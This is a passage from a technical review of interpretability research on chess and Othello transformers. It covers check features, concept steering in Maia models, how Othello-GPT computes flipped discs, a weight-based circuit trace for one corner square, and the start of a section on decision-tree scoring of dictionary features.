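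When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the plus sign and left the move unchanged, the 30 features almost never fired. The network still knew something about the check, however. Its rate of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%, a smaller drop than they would expect if it had ignored the check completely. Given a game that stops just before a plus sign, it also predicts the sign correctly about 97% of the time. So the network can work out from the position that a move gives check, but these features mostly depend on the symbol. (The project took five days, and its authors warn that it may contain bugs.)

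Comparing against the random network doesn't reveal this shortcut. The random network's coverage of check is only 0.13, because the plus sign is several characters back by the time White is about to move, and an untrained network can't reliably carry it forward. A large gap between the trained and random networks therefore shows that the feature reflects something learned, but the trained network may have learned only to remember a symbol.

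The features still affect the network's output. Raising all 30 to 30% of their maximum activation greatly increased the score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, in positions with and without a check. It also raised the scores of characters that can't occur at that point in the notation. Almost half of the features in this dictionary are active mainly at one type of place in the text, such as after a full stop or an x, so many of them probably help spell out the move.

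Different features in the dictionary respond to different kinds of check. Feature 3911 responds to checks from a knight, 3168 to checks from a rook or queen at the side, and 2794 mostly to checks from a bishop or queen at the top left. Features 614 and 2381 both respond to a rook or queen above the king and are highly correlated with each other. These features are "perfect" in precision but not in recall, since many checks don't activate them. Most of the descriptions have exceptions.

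The direction-specific features closely parallel detectors for one line in Othello. They suggest that a dictionary can contain both a compact feature and narrow ones for the same concept. The coverage score of 1.00 requires at least one feature, in some dictionary, that detects essentially every check. The plus sign that marks a check makes such a feature easy to build. Othello-GPT has no such shortcut, because its move lists don't mark legal moves or flips.

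### Chess networks that read the board

More recent chess studies avoid the notation problem by using networks that take the board position as input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) study Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given skill level. They label positions with 172 concepts, including threats to individual pieces, and linear probes detect these with about 96% accuracy on average.

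They also train an SAE, select the features most closely associated with each concept, and amplify them. They test this on positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. At the lowest skill levels, amplifying the selected features raises the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raises it only to 16.3%.

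| In positions where the imitated player is too weak to find the best move | No change | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that fail to deal with the concept, such as a threat | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% |

Compared with a coverage score, this is better evidence that features related to threats influence the choice of move. It doesn't show whether a threat is represented by a single feature or a group of narrow ones, because Jiao and colleagues choose the number of features separately for each concept and amplify them together. Either could produce the same improvement.

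*Chessformer* (2026) presents transcoder features for a successor, Maia-3. People wrote the labels after looking at the squares where each feature is most active. In layer 3, one feature marks an enemy knight or bishop that is on the edge of the board and pinned to a rook. Another marks an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Of the first ten features in the layer, nine have a description and one is listed as not interpretable. The labels have no precision or recall scores, a limitation they share with the Fudan catalogue.

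Several of these features combine a general relation with a particular configuration. The knight feature requires a specific attacker and defender but is not tied to a square. In their study of Leela Chess Zero, Lin and colleagues sort features into similar categories, including captures, tactics and piece movement. The closest to a legality feature is active on the destination of the move the network is about to choose. Such features mostly appear in later layers, as legality features do in Othello-GPT, but they mark a preferred move rather than every legal one.

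Maia-3 and Leela Chess Zero can represent features that apply anywhere on the board more easily than Othello-GPT can. Both use separate vectors for different squares, so a single "pinned piece" feature can be active at any square, and the vector it appears in identifies the location. Othello-GPT has to represent all 64 squares in one vector at each move, so "C5 is legal" and "E3 is legal" need different directions even if the network computes them in exactly the same way. The absence of a location-free legality feature from its residual stream would therefore be weak evidence for separate local rules.

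## Attempts to explain how flipped tiles are computed

Othello-GPT can compute which squares are occupied just from which ones appear in the move list. Computing the colours of the discs is much harder, because one move can flip discs in up to eight directions and the list doesn't record these flips. Whether a line flips depends on the colours just before the move, which in turn depend on every earlier flip that affected those discs, back to the opening.

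*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately a classifier can predict the board without computing flips. A classifier that knows who placed each disc, but never simulates a flip, gets 80% of squares right, against 46% for chance. However, nearly half the squares on an average board are empty, and those are easy to classify. If the classifier gets all of them right, it must be wrong about more than a third of the discs.

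Li and colleagues' linear probe for black, white and empty scores 74% in Garg's comparison. This is below the no-flip baseline, so the score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty scores 99%. The baseline with these labels is 81%, and the probe closes 92% of the gap between that and a perfect score, so the network clearly computes the effect of flips somehow.

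### A probe for "flipped"

The first clue to how it does so was the probe for flipped discs that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023. Its score rises through the layers along with that of their board probe:

| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board (mine, theirs, empty), accuracy in % | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Flipped or not flipped, F1 out of 100 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

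(The paper's notation suggests that the first column comes from before layer 0. But at that point a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so the 90.9% must come from after the layer.)

Flips can be partly decoded after a single layer, whose attention heads receive only the moves and their order as input. Board accuracy after that layer is well above Garg's 81% for a classifier that ignores flips, although the two figures come from different test games. The network seems to compute a rough estimate of the flips in the first layer and refine it in later ones, rather than first computing the board before the latest move and then flipping discs.

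Nanda and colleagues had not expected to find a "flipped" direction. A flip is the difference between two successive boards, so it is useful to a program that updates its board one move at a time, but a transformer can't do that for a whole game. Nanda and colleagues took the direction as a hint about the rest of the board circuit.

Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a newly flipped disc shifts the predicted moves towards those that would be legal without the flip, which suggests that the network uses its record of flips. But a newly flipped disc always belongs to the player who just moved, so it is "theirs" from the next player's viewpoint. The "flipped" direction could therefore contain some of the "theirs" direction, and subtracting it could change the disc's colour directly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

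Another possibility is that the network never gets some flips right. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only the discs that make each legal move playable. Board accuracy also drops late in the game, perhaps because simpler circuits are enough once most empty squares are legal. The network still uses the board at this stage, though, since changing disc colours after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

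### Copying colours from earlier moves

In early 2025, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* gave a more detailed account, based on Maar's bachelor's thesis. It proposes that attention recovers what colour each disc was before the latest move, and the MLP layers then add the new disc and flip the others as needed.

Maar calls the first part the Previous Color Circuit. It relies on the fact that most attention heads look mainly at one player's moves. "Mine" heads attend to positions an even number of moves back, and "yours" heads to positions an odd number of moves back. The labels "mine" and "theirs" swap every turn, so copying a colour correctly requires this:

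| What a head reads at the earlier position | A "mine" head should write | A "yours" head should write |
|---|---|---|
| The disc is mine | Mine | Theirs |
| The disc is theirs | Theirs | Mine |
| The disc has just flipped (and so is theirs) | Theirs | Mine |

Maar tested this hypothesis on the weights by multiplying a direction such as "D3 is theirs" by a head's value-output matrix, then calculating the cosine similarity between the result and the direction that separates "theirs" from "mine". A positive similarity means the head writes "theirs" when it reads that fact, and a negative one means it writes "mine". The results largely matched the hypothesis, and "flipped" had a larger effect on the colour written than "mine" or "theirs" did.

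The same test against the "flipped" direction gave more surprising results. If a disc was already "theirs" before the latest move, that move can't have flipped it, because players flip only the other side's discs. Maar therefore expected heads that mark a disc as already "theirs" to write "not flipped" as well, but they wrote something else.

These tests use only the value-output weights, so they don't explain how much attention each earlier move gets. Maar reports that the attention patterns usually favour recent moves and are almost the same from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007, which would make this omission less important. But the patterns may still vary enough to matter, because a variance of 0.0007 is a standard deviation of about 0.026, and a head that spreads its attention over 15 moves gives each one only 0.067 on average.

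An example shows how the two parts fit together. It concerns D3, which is one of the four central squares in Maar's notation (rows are letters and columns run from 0 to 7). At position 16 in the game, Black flips D3 to black. At position 19, White has just moved, so black discs are "mine":

1. Before the attention part of layer 1, the network has D3 as "theirs", or white.
2. Attention changes this to "mine", with the largest contribution coming from position 16.
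3. The MLP part then writes "flipped" and "theirs", because White's latest move has turned D3 white.

The network's answer matches the final board at the beginning and end, but not at the second step. That step gives the correct colour from before White's move, which the MLP needs to determine whether D3 flips. This could also explain some of the swings that Lin and colleagues saw in the probe's estimates.

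The example also shows how the circuit can correct mistakes. At position 18, the network still wrongly represented D3 as white. The heads can correct this because they combine information from roughly the last ten moves and give extra weight to moves that flipped the disc, whereas a head that copied only the previous board would have repeated the error.

To measure how much of the attention layers' behaviour the circuit explains, Maar reduced the residual stream to its average value plus the directions for "mine", "theirs" and "flipped". Maar compared the colours that a probe read from the resulting attention output with those it read from the unmodified output. Across 64,000 games, the colours matched for 81.8% of occupied squares, and agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, square and position in the game. Using only the "flipped" directions gave 76.8% agreement, so most of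 the circuit's success seems to come from tracking when each disc last flipped.

The 81.8% measures agreement with what the attention layers wrote, not with the true board. It is also a little hard to judge, because three directions for each of 64 squares can span up to 192 of the 512 dimensions, and Maar doesn't report how well a random subspace of that size would do. Maar describes the circuit as a rough approximation.

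Attention also matters in later layers. In the same post, Maar gave the final MLP layer only the outputs of layer 0 and the final attention layer. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Most of what layers 1 to 6 contribute, including any flips they compute, must therefore reach the final MLP through the final attention layer.

### The flip neurons that failed a test

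For the second half of the account, Maar proposed that individual MLP neurons detect lines that need to flip. In the D3 example, neuron L1N1411 in layer 1 wrote "D3 is flipped". Its input weights suggest that it is active when a player has just placed a disc on F5, G6 or H7 and the line back to C2 needs to flip, with C2 already "theirs".

All these squares lie on one diagonal, with D3 and E4 between C2 and F5. Nobody can play on E4, a central square, so F5, G6 and H7 are the only moves that can flip D3 with C2 as the anchor. If Maar's reading is right, L1N1411 covers every move for one anchor and direction. That would make it broader than a detector for a single line pattern but much narrower than one for any flip of D3.

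Maar generalised this into a set of rules. Each rule specifies an anchor disc that is "theirs", a direction, and a run of one to six "mine" discs that lie on the line before the anchor and have to flip. This is a line pattern one move later, when the empty square holds the new disc and the run still has its old colour.

Maar then matched neurons to rules by comparing each neuron's average activation when each rule was true with its average when the rule was false, over 10,000 games. A difference above 0.17 counted as a match. Most rules matched few or no neurons, but some matched a great many, especially in later layers.

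This criterion is loose. The network's activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so a difference above 0.17 guarantees that the neuron is positive on average when the rule is true, but the neuron may also be active when the rule is false. Lin and colleagues required an F1 score above 0.99 for their strictest matches between neurons and legal moves, and Maar acknowledges that this definition could have been stricter.

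For each move, Maar worked out which rules were true, kept only the neurons matched to them, and fixed all the others at their average values. The score measured how often this reduced network agreed with the original on squares where the original's representation of whether the tile was flipped changed from one layer to the next. For comparison, Maar fixed every neuron at its average.

The selected neurons did no better than having no active neurons, except in later layers, where the rules matched so many neurons that much of the layer remained intact. A second version, which replaced each selected neuron's activation with its typical value when its rule was true, didn't support the theory either. The setup did work for L1N1411 in the original example.

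Maar had expected a good result because many neurons had suitable weights and there were two examples of a single neuron causing a flip. Maar concludes in the post that it would have been better to pick rules at random and check their neurons before running a large experiment.

Maar regards the failure as mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' claim that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence does seem mild, since Maar warns that the test covered only one specific set of rules and that the code might contain a bug. Neuron L1N421 wouldn't fit that set exactly, because its activation depends on whether two squares are occupied, not on whose discs are on them. A model could compute flips using a bag of such approximate rules and still fail this test.

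The theory could also have scored lower because of something it didn't try to explain. The changes between layers that the score counts include cases where an earlier layer wrongly marked a disc as flipped and a later layer corrected this. No flip rule is true for that disc, so the selection keeps no neurons for correcting the mistake. These cases would be common if early layers make tentative predictions and later layers correct them, as the layer scores suggest.

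Later work with decision trees does not settle how the network computes flips. Singh and colleagues describe Maar's circuits for carrying ownership changes forward as not rule-based, and therefore outside the scope of their method. Their trees also receive "this disc has just flipped" as an input, calculated from the true board, so they can describe what a neuron does with flips but not how the network computes them. The trees fit best in layers 5 and 6, by which point the flip probe has already peaked.

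### Building each board from the last one

In March 2025, the researcher who had trained the 6×6 network tried a different approach. The "inductive" theory was that the network takes the previous board, applies the latest move and flips the captured discs, layer by layer. For each square, using the labels of the player who moves next, this amounts to

$$\text{theirs}_{\text{now}} = \text{theirs}_{\text{before}} + \text{captured} + \text{just played}$$

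where every term is 0 or 1. The opponent's old discs stay theirs, the discs they capture become theirs, and so does the disc they have just placed. At most one term on the right can be 1, so the equation is exact.

The researcher trained linear probes for the previous board and for captured squares. With the first move excluded, the previous-board probes were almost as accurate as those for the current board, which reached 99.1% for "theirs" versus "mine" between attention and the MLP in layer 5. Plotted by layer, accuracy was already better than chance at the embedding, before any layer had run, and the model seemed to need only about five layers to compute the board.

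The theory cannot be literally true, because applying one move per layer would take 31 layers to reach the last positions of a 6×6 game, and the network has eight. The researcher concluded that the network must compute parts of the board in parallel across many positions. For captures, the researcher suggested that the network starts with the squares that a given move usually captures and then rules some out, for example because they are empty.

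The equation also limits what the probes can show. If the current board, the captures and the latest move are all linearly readable, the previous board is too, because one can subtract the other terms. A previous-board probe should therefore work well even if the network never uses the previous board. The same applies to a "captured" probe if both boards are readable.

A weaker form of the inductive theory could still be true, though neither study tested it. Maar found that in each layer the board is very accurate up to some point in the game, after which accuracy starts to fall. Overall accuracy rises with depth, so that point presumably comes later in deeper layers. Each layer might then extend the reliable part of the game by several moves, using boards that earlier layers computed for previous positions.

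The researcher on the 6×6 project didn't find a circuit for captures. Many of the extra probes weren't very useful, and the researcher moved on to the easier problem of empty squares. The write-up only suggests how an attention head might detect captures, by attending to earlier moves on squares that the latest move could capture and checking who owns the discs there. In a later project, the same researcher traced one corner square in more detail.

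### Heat maps and stable discs

Probes are trained to detect flips, so they can't show whether a dictionary trained without flip labels would contain flip features. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream after each layer of their eight-layer Othello-GPT and compared the SAE features with linear probes. They conclude that some layers appear to encode dynamic features such as flips.

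For disc colour, they trained SAEs from ten random starting points. From each SAE, they took the top 50 features that could classify a square's state with an AUROC above 0.7 and counted how often each square appeared. The earlier project that matched only 9 of 180 board facts had required an AUROC of 0.9. They present the counts as a heat map of the board for each layer, but give no overall score for a layer.

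The heat map is strongest at the corners and edges in the first layer, and strong in the centre and along the edges in the second and fourth. Central discs flip often, so Du and colleagues suggest that the features "could" be capturing this. Their evidence on flips is visual and indirect. They never labelled which discs had just flipped or scored a feature against such a label, and a feature for the colour of a central disc would produce the same bright spot.

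The comparison with linear probes has a similar problem. Du and colleagues find that probe accuracy rises with depth, as in earlier work, but argue that SAEs reveal clearer structure. Their heat map for SAEs shows how well features classify squares, while their heat map for probes counts MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe for "my colour". Because the maps measure different things, a difference between them doesn't show that SAEs describe the network better.

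The study's numerical results concern *stability*, meaning that no later move can flip a disc. Du and colleagues labelled 104,000 boards from 2,000 games and looked for features that predict whether a given square is stable with an AUROC above 0.8. Adding up the matches between features and squares that they list gives these totals:

| Layer (counted from 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
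| First random seed | 8 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Second random seed | 19 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Both seeds peak in layers 2 to 4. The best single score is 0.95, for a layer 2 feature and a corner square.

A corner disc can never flip, so a corner is stable exactly when it is occupied. One layer 2 feature scores 0.95 for the corner at the end of the first row, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares down the edge. A feature that only detects a disc in that corner could produce this pattern, because discs further along the edge count as stable only if they connect to a corner.

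The labels make this more likely. As Du and colleagues describe the rule, an edge disc counts as stable if it is next to a stable disc, even if the two differ in colour. Suppose Black holds a corner, White holds the next square along the edge, and the square after that is empty. The rule counts White's disc as stable, but Black can flip it by playing on the empty square. The labels therefore partly measure whether discs fill the edge from the corner outwards.

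Du and colleagues acknowledge that their results vary between seeds and that the "stability" features may be combinations of simpler features for edges and corners. Even a perfect stability feature would do little to explain how the model computes flips, because it would indicate which discs can't be flipped later, rather than which have just been flipped.

### When flips become readable

The studies that measured flips or looked for their causes all place the computation in the early layers. Nanda and colleagues' probe passes an F1 of 90 after the third layer and gains little after the fifth. L1N1411 and L1N421 are in the second layer, as is L1M379, the feature at the centre of the Fudan group's flip circuit, although the Fudan group used a smaller network. Du and colleagues' heat maps are compatible with this timing but don't test it.

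No study has yet identified a set of components that computes flips across the whole board. The proposed neurons explain flips along particular lines, and the one attempt to compute the network's flips with a selected set of these neurons failed. It is also unclear how a second-layer neuron gets the information it needs about who owned the discs before the latest move, since many of the network's estimates for earlier positions are still wrong at that stage.

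Researchers could investigate how the network computes flips by sorting them by how often the discs on the line have already changed colour. If the network builds each board from earlier ones, flips that depend on long histories should become readable in later layers than flips of newly placed discs. If it relies mainly on rules of thumb about the latest move, the number of earlier changes should affect how often its initial estimate is wrong, but not necessarily how many layers correcting it takes.

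## One corner square traced from move tokens to legality

The Fudan group found a feature for "b-3 is legal" but did not trace it back to the board. Alfred Wong traced the legality of one move, the corner A1, back to the list of moves. Wong had earlier used probes to look for flips in a 6×6 network. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page dates Wong's post, "Some OthelloGPT Circuits", to 15 April 2025 and lists it with six points and no comments.

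### A small network and twelve dictionaries

Wong trained a new network for the project, with three layers, a residual stream of 128 numbers and about 600,000 parameters. Its top prediction is legal 99.3% of the time, so roughly one in 140 is illegal. Each layer has four dictionaries, which makes twelve in all:

| Part of the layer | Type | What it receives | What it has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
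| First LayerNorm (LN1) | Transcoder | The residual stream entering the layer | The rescaled vector that attention reads |
| Attention | SAE | The heads' results, before the output matrix | The same vector |
| Second LayerNorm (LN2) | Transcoder | The residual stream after attention | The rescaled vector that the MLP reads |
| MLP | Transcoder | The rescaled vector | The MLP's output |

All twelve dictionaries recover at least 94% of the loss. If deleting a layer's output raised the network's loss from 2.0 to 4.0, a dictionary that recovers 94% would bring it down to 2.12. This is good for one dictionary, but a trace from A1's score to the moves passes through many dictionaries, and their errors could add up.

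Unusually, Wong trained dictionaries, called LayerNorm transcoders, to imitate LayerNorm, whereas He and colleagues held its rescaling constant. Wong doesn't strongly claim that such dictionaries help "or even make sense", but they seemed to make features in different layers line up better, and they let Wong set aside the objection that LayerNorm isn't linear.

### A score from the weights alone

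Wong's graph has a node for every live feature, plus nodes for the input moves and the output scores. A LayerNorm feature can receive links from the initial embedding and from anything that earlier attention and MLP layers added to the residual stream. An attention or MLP feature can receive links only from the LayerNorm immediately before it, because that LayerNorm's output is its only input.

The strength of a link into an MLP feature *f* from an earlier feature *u* is

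$$R(f, u) = e_f \cdot d_u$$

where $e_f$ is the encoder vector of *f* and $d_u$ is the decoder vector of *u*, both scaled to length 1. This *relevance* is the cosine of the angle between what *u* writes and what *f* looks for. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, in which case *u* suppresses *f*.

Links through attention need an extra matrix. To link an earlier feature to one in an attention dictionary, Wong multiplies the earlier feature's decoder vector by the head's value matrix and compares the result with the attention feature's decoder vector. To link an attention feature to a later LayerNorm, Wong first applies the output matrix to the attention feature. Wong also splits every attention feature into one node per head, and acknowledges that this probably weakens the scores of features that several heads compute together.

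Relevance is computed from the model's weights, without recorded activations, so it covers every game at once. He and colleagues' Approximate Direct Contribution uses recorded activations, so it describes only the boards they selected. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a language model. Patching on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. In Othello, a trace on a board where A1 is legal because it flips tiles in its column would miss how A1 can also be legal along its row, while relevance can find both.

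The price is that several things that matter on a real board drop out of the calculation.

Relevance doesn't account for how active the earlier feature is. Suppose one feature has a relevance of 0.8 and an activation of 0.5, and another has a relevance of 0.3 and an activation of 4. With unit-length vectors, the first contributes 0.4 and the second 1.2, yet ranking by relevance puts the first one higher. Two features could even be strongly linked and never be active in the same game.

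Relevance also ignores the query-key weights, which attention patterns depend on. A link through a head therefore means only that the head would pass the information on if it attended to the right move.

The relevance scores also leave out the later feature's threshold, which may be the most awkward omission for legality. A feature might add two inputs, each 0 or 1, and activate if the total exceeds a threshold. It computes an OR if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND if it is 1.5. The directions are the same in both cases, so the relevance scores are too. Since legality is an OR of ANDs, the scores alone can't show which part of the formula a feature computes.

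Wong took the links between nodes from the weights but used activations from ordinary runs of the network to interpret the nodes. To label each feature, Wong averaged the boards on which it is active, counting boards more heavily where it is more active.

### Two lines feed one legality feature

Wong began at the score for A1. To keep the tree readable, Wong kept only the strongest positive and strongest negative links at each LayerNorm and MLP feature, and the two strongest links at each attention feature. Wong then followed the strongest link at every step.

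In the feature names, *m1f145* is feature 145 of the transcoder for layer 1's MLP (layers count from 0), *a0f416h6* is head 6's part of feature 416 in layer 0's attention dictionary, and *LN2l2f256* is feature 256 of the transcoder for the second LayerNorm in layer 2. These are the main features near the output:

| Feature | When it is active | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| a0f416h6 | A1 is occupied | Suppresses LN2l2f256 |
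| m1f759 | A1 is occupied | Suppresses LN2l2f256 |
| m1f145 | A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine | Activates LN2l2f256 |
| m1f154 | A1 empty, B1 theirs, C1 mine | Activates LN2l2f256 |
| LN2l2f256 | A1 is legal | Activates m2f683 |
| m2f683 | A1 is legal, except on the final move | Lowers A1's score |

Features m1f145 and m1f154 look like configuration-specific detectors. Each matches one line pattern along an edge of the board, and the two have roughly the same relevance for LN2l2f256, as expected of mirror images. LN2l2f256, which Wong calls a "union feature", is a compact legality feature that is active on "A1 legal" boards in general.

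The same network has detectors for particular disc patterns in its middle layer and a feature for the whole concept just before the last MLP. Training an SAE at only one of these depths might have revealed mostly one kind of feature, which could have led to the wrong conclusion about the network.

Two features can also block legality through negative links whenever A1 is occupied. The Fudan catalogue only hinted at this arrangement. The block would be unnecessary if every line detector checked the corner perfectly, so perhaps some of them don't.

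One level further down, Wong found that three pieces of evidence activate the A1-A2-A3 detector. (The text gives the other detector's number here, but the pattern and the figure caption both match m1f145.) The tree continues down to the embeddings of individual moves. Wong describes the process as probabilistic, with reliable facts, such as whether a square is empty, combining into larger patterns.

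Separate detectors, one for each line, activate the compact legality feature. This is close to what Lin and colleagues would predict if the model used many local rules.

Part of that result was guaranteed, though. A transcoder feature is a weighted sum with a threshold, and the four C5 boards showed that no such unit can cover two lines if it reads the squares separately. So any transcoder that described this stage well would have needed more than one feature. But it didn't have to produce features that each cleanly match one line, or a later feature that joins them, so those parts of the result are evidence about the network.

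It is less clear where the joining takes place. LN2l2f256 belongs to a LayerNorm, which only rescales and so can't compute an OR. More likely, the line detectors write partly in a shared direction, their outputs add up in the residual stream, and the dictionary's threshold turns the sum into a feature that is on or off. The network's own thresholds come one step later, in the neurons of the last MLP.

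### Why the edges are the easy case

The rules of Othello make these two patterns unusually simple to detect. A disc on A2 can be flipped only along the edge, because every other line through A2 ends at that square, and a flip along the edge needs a disc on A1. So as long as A1 is empty, A2 still has the colour of whoever played it.

A3 is nearly as simple. It too can flip only along the edge, and because A1 is empty, the disc bounding the flipped run on the corner side has to be the one on A2. If A2 is theirs, A3 can have flipped from mine to theirs but never back. The pattern "A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine" therefore means that nobody has played A1, the opponent played A2, the player to move played A3, and the opponent hasn't captured A3 since.

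A network can read most of that directly from the move list, because the move number normally shows who placed each disc. This may be why a three-layer network can have the detector in its second layer. It also means the A1 circuit reveals little about how networks compute flips, because the circuit hardly depends on them.

The diagonal is harder. Its shortest pattern is "A1 empty, B2 theirs, C3 mine". Even while A1 is empty, B2 can flip along three lines and C3 along four, and C3 is one of the central squares, which are occupied from the start. Wong's trace doesn't include a detector for this pattern, which would need a much better reconstruction of the board.

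### A legality feature that lowers the score

The strongest link into A1's score comes from m2f683 in the last MLP. Its average board shows A1 as legal, and one might expect it to raise the score for A1. It does the opposite. Wong found similar features when tracing the scores of other squares, and lists what they have in common:

- They write almost exactly against the square's output direction, with a cosine below −0.95.
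- When they are active, the square is legal more than half the time.
- They are never active when the network is predicting the final move.

Scoring m2f683 against the board would not reveal any of this. If a researcher found that it matched "A1 is legal" and amplified it to make the network play A1, that move would become less likely. Precision, recall and AUROC describe when a feature is active, but its effect depends on its decoder vector and on how later parts of the network use the result.

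The other compact feature, LN2l2f256, doesn't raise A1's score directly either, because the LayerNorm it describes feeds only the MLP. The path Wong follows in most detail therefore runs from a pattern that makes A1 legal to a lower score for A1. Something else must raise the score by more than m2f683 lowers it, or the network would rarely predict A1. Wong doesn't interpret the links that do this.

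Wong guesses that the inhibitory features lower the score of a legal move to even out the probabilities in the middle of the game, when there are many legal moves. The network might count these moves, but Wong thinks it more likely that it learned how many to expect at each point in a game. The guess is consistent with the feature being inactive on the final move, when only one square is left and there is nothing to even out.

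Counting can't be the whole mechanism. Softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, already divides the total among the legal moves if their scores are equal. Say two squares are legal, with scores of 10 and 8, and the other 30 have a score of 0:

| | First legal move | Second legal move | All illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 10 and 8 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Both lowered by 4 | 83% | 11% | 6% |
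| Only the first lowered, by 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

Lowering the scores of two legal moves equally gives more probability to illegal moves. To make the two moves equally likely, the network has to lower the higher score more. One reason the scores might differ is that a move can be legal along several lines, and each line detector may add to its score. If m2f683 is more active when two or three lines qualify than when one does, it could be limiting that sum. Wong didn't sort the boards by the number of qualifying lines, though it would be easy to do.

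The phenomenon itself is probably real, since Lin and colleagues had already used ablations to find neurons in the last layer of a much larger network that suppress legal moves.

### How much the graph can support

Wong shows two of the 12 line patterns for A1, both non-diagonal and with a run of one disc. The other ten may have detectors among the weaker links, since Wong looked only at the two strongest positive and two strongest negative links into LN2l2f256. Some patterns may share a detector. An average board can't rule this out, because if m1f145 were also weakly active for "A2 theirs, A3 theirs, A4 mine", A3 would look only slightly less "mine" on average. Recall for LN2l2f256 across the 12 patterns would directly test whether the feature covers them all, but the post doesn't report it.

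Relevance also favours features with few inputs. If a feature responds equally to *k* perpendicular directions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1 for a feature with a single input but 0.29 for a union of 12 line detectors. Wong reports much higher scores for the inhibitory features than for the union feature, and attributes this to the inhibitory features responding to one direction, legality, instead of many pieces of evidence. A strong link therefore partly reflects how few inputs the later feature has, so following the strongest link at every step favours such features, whether or not they matter most to the prediction.

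Weak links are hard to trust because features can overlap by accident. In 128 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, and the best match among 1,000 random candidates would reach nearly 0.3, about the same as a real link into a 12-way union. Learned features aren't random, though, and the top four links into LN2l2f256 seem safe enough because they all concern whether A1 is legal, which would be very unlikely by chance. The missing ten patterns could be much harder to distinguish from noise using this score alone.

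Some overlaps are systematic. In the larger 6×6 network, Wong found a neuron in layer 5 that detects "F2 empty, F3 theirs, F4 mine" and raises the score for F2. The output direction for F2 overlaps with the directions for "E3 theirs" and "D4 mine", the discs that would make F2 legal along a diagonal. When the neuron raises F2's score, it therefore also writes a little of both directions, even though it detects neither disc. A later feature that detects a disc on E3 would appear to depend on this neuron.

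Wong presents the graph as evidence that patch-free methods can produce interpretable computational graphs at scale. The claim about scale is premature, since the graph covers one of 32 output squares in a 600,000-parameter network. The method certainly uses little compute, and Wong thinks it could be efficient enough to evaluate circuits while the dictionaries are still training.

The post makes a better case for studying features and circuits together. Wong argues that it is never clear whether a feature studied in isolation is at the right level of detail, and that seeing its place in a circuit helps. It helps for A1, where "A1-A2-A3" and "A1 is legal" stop looking like competing descriptions of the same thing once we see that the first feeds into the second.

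Wong left confirmation by activation patching to future work. A suitable test would switch off m1f145 on boards where A1-A2-A3 is the only line that makes A1 legal, and on boards where only A1-B1-C1 does. If the graph is right, LN2l2f256 should stop activating on the first set and hardly change on the second. Othello has few enough line patterns to check all 12 for A1, and then all 316 for the whole 6×6 board.

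## Decision trees fitted to thousands of features on a 6×6 board

Wong interpreted a small number of features by hand. In a March 2026 UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhiyuan Zhang scored more than 12,000 automatically. Simple rules about the board describe many first-layer features almost perfectly, but very few last-layer features. Zhang concludes that the late layers form complex, distributed representations. If so, that counts against the local-rules account, which predicts that late features should match short line patterns.

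The network has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 neurons in each MLP layer. It was trained on about 5.7 million random games on the 6×6 board. Zhang measures its *top-k accuracy*, which is the share of its *k* highest-scoring moves that are legal in a position with *k* legal moves. The network scores 99.62%. This test is stricter than checking only the top prediction, because a perfect score requires ranking every legal move above every illegal one.

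### Dictionaries trained only on predictions

Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer, twelve dictionaries in all, each with 8,192 features. They use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold θ:

$$h_i = z_i \ \text{ if } \ z_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The usual loss for a JumpReLU SAE, as given in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Zhang keeps the penalty but drops the reconstruction error:

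$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_0$$

The first term measures how badly the frozen network predicts the next move when the dictionary's output replaces the original vector. Training therefore rewards any output that leads to good predictions, whether or not it resembles what the network originally computed.

Inserting any one dictionary changes top-k accuracy by no more than 0.33 percentage points. Zhang treats this as near-perfect reconstruction, and much of the thesis depends on the resulting argument that any features without a clear meaning must reflect the network's own representations rather than poor training.

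### The trees and their scores

For each feature, Zhang fitted decision trees that predict whether it is active from about 700 yes-or-no facts. The facts cover:

- the disc on each square, both as black or white and as mine or theirs
- the latest move, earlier moves, and which squares players have already used
- the squares that the latest move flipped, and the directions of those flips
- the neighbours of the square just played, and the lines through it
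- the stage of the game, disc counts, corners and edges
- the number of legal moves and their "spatial distribution"

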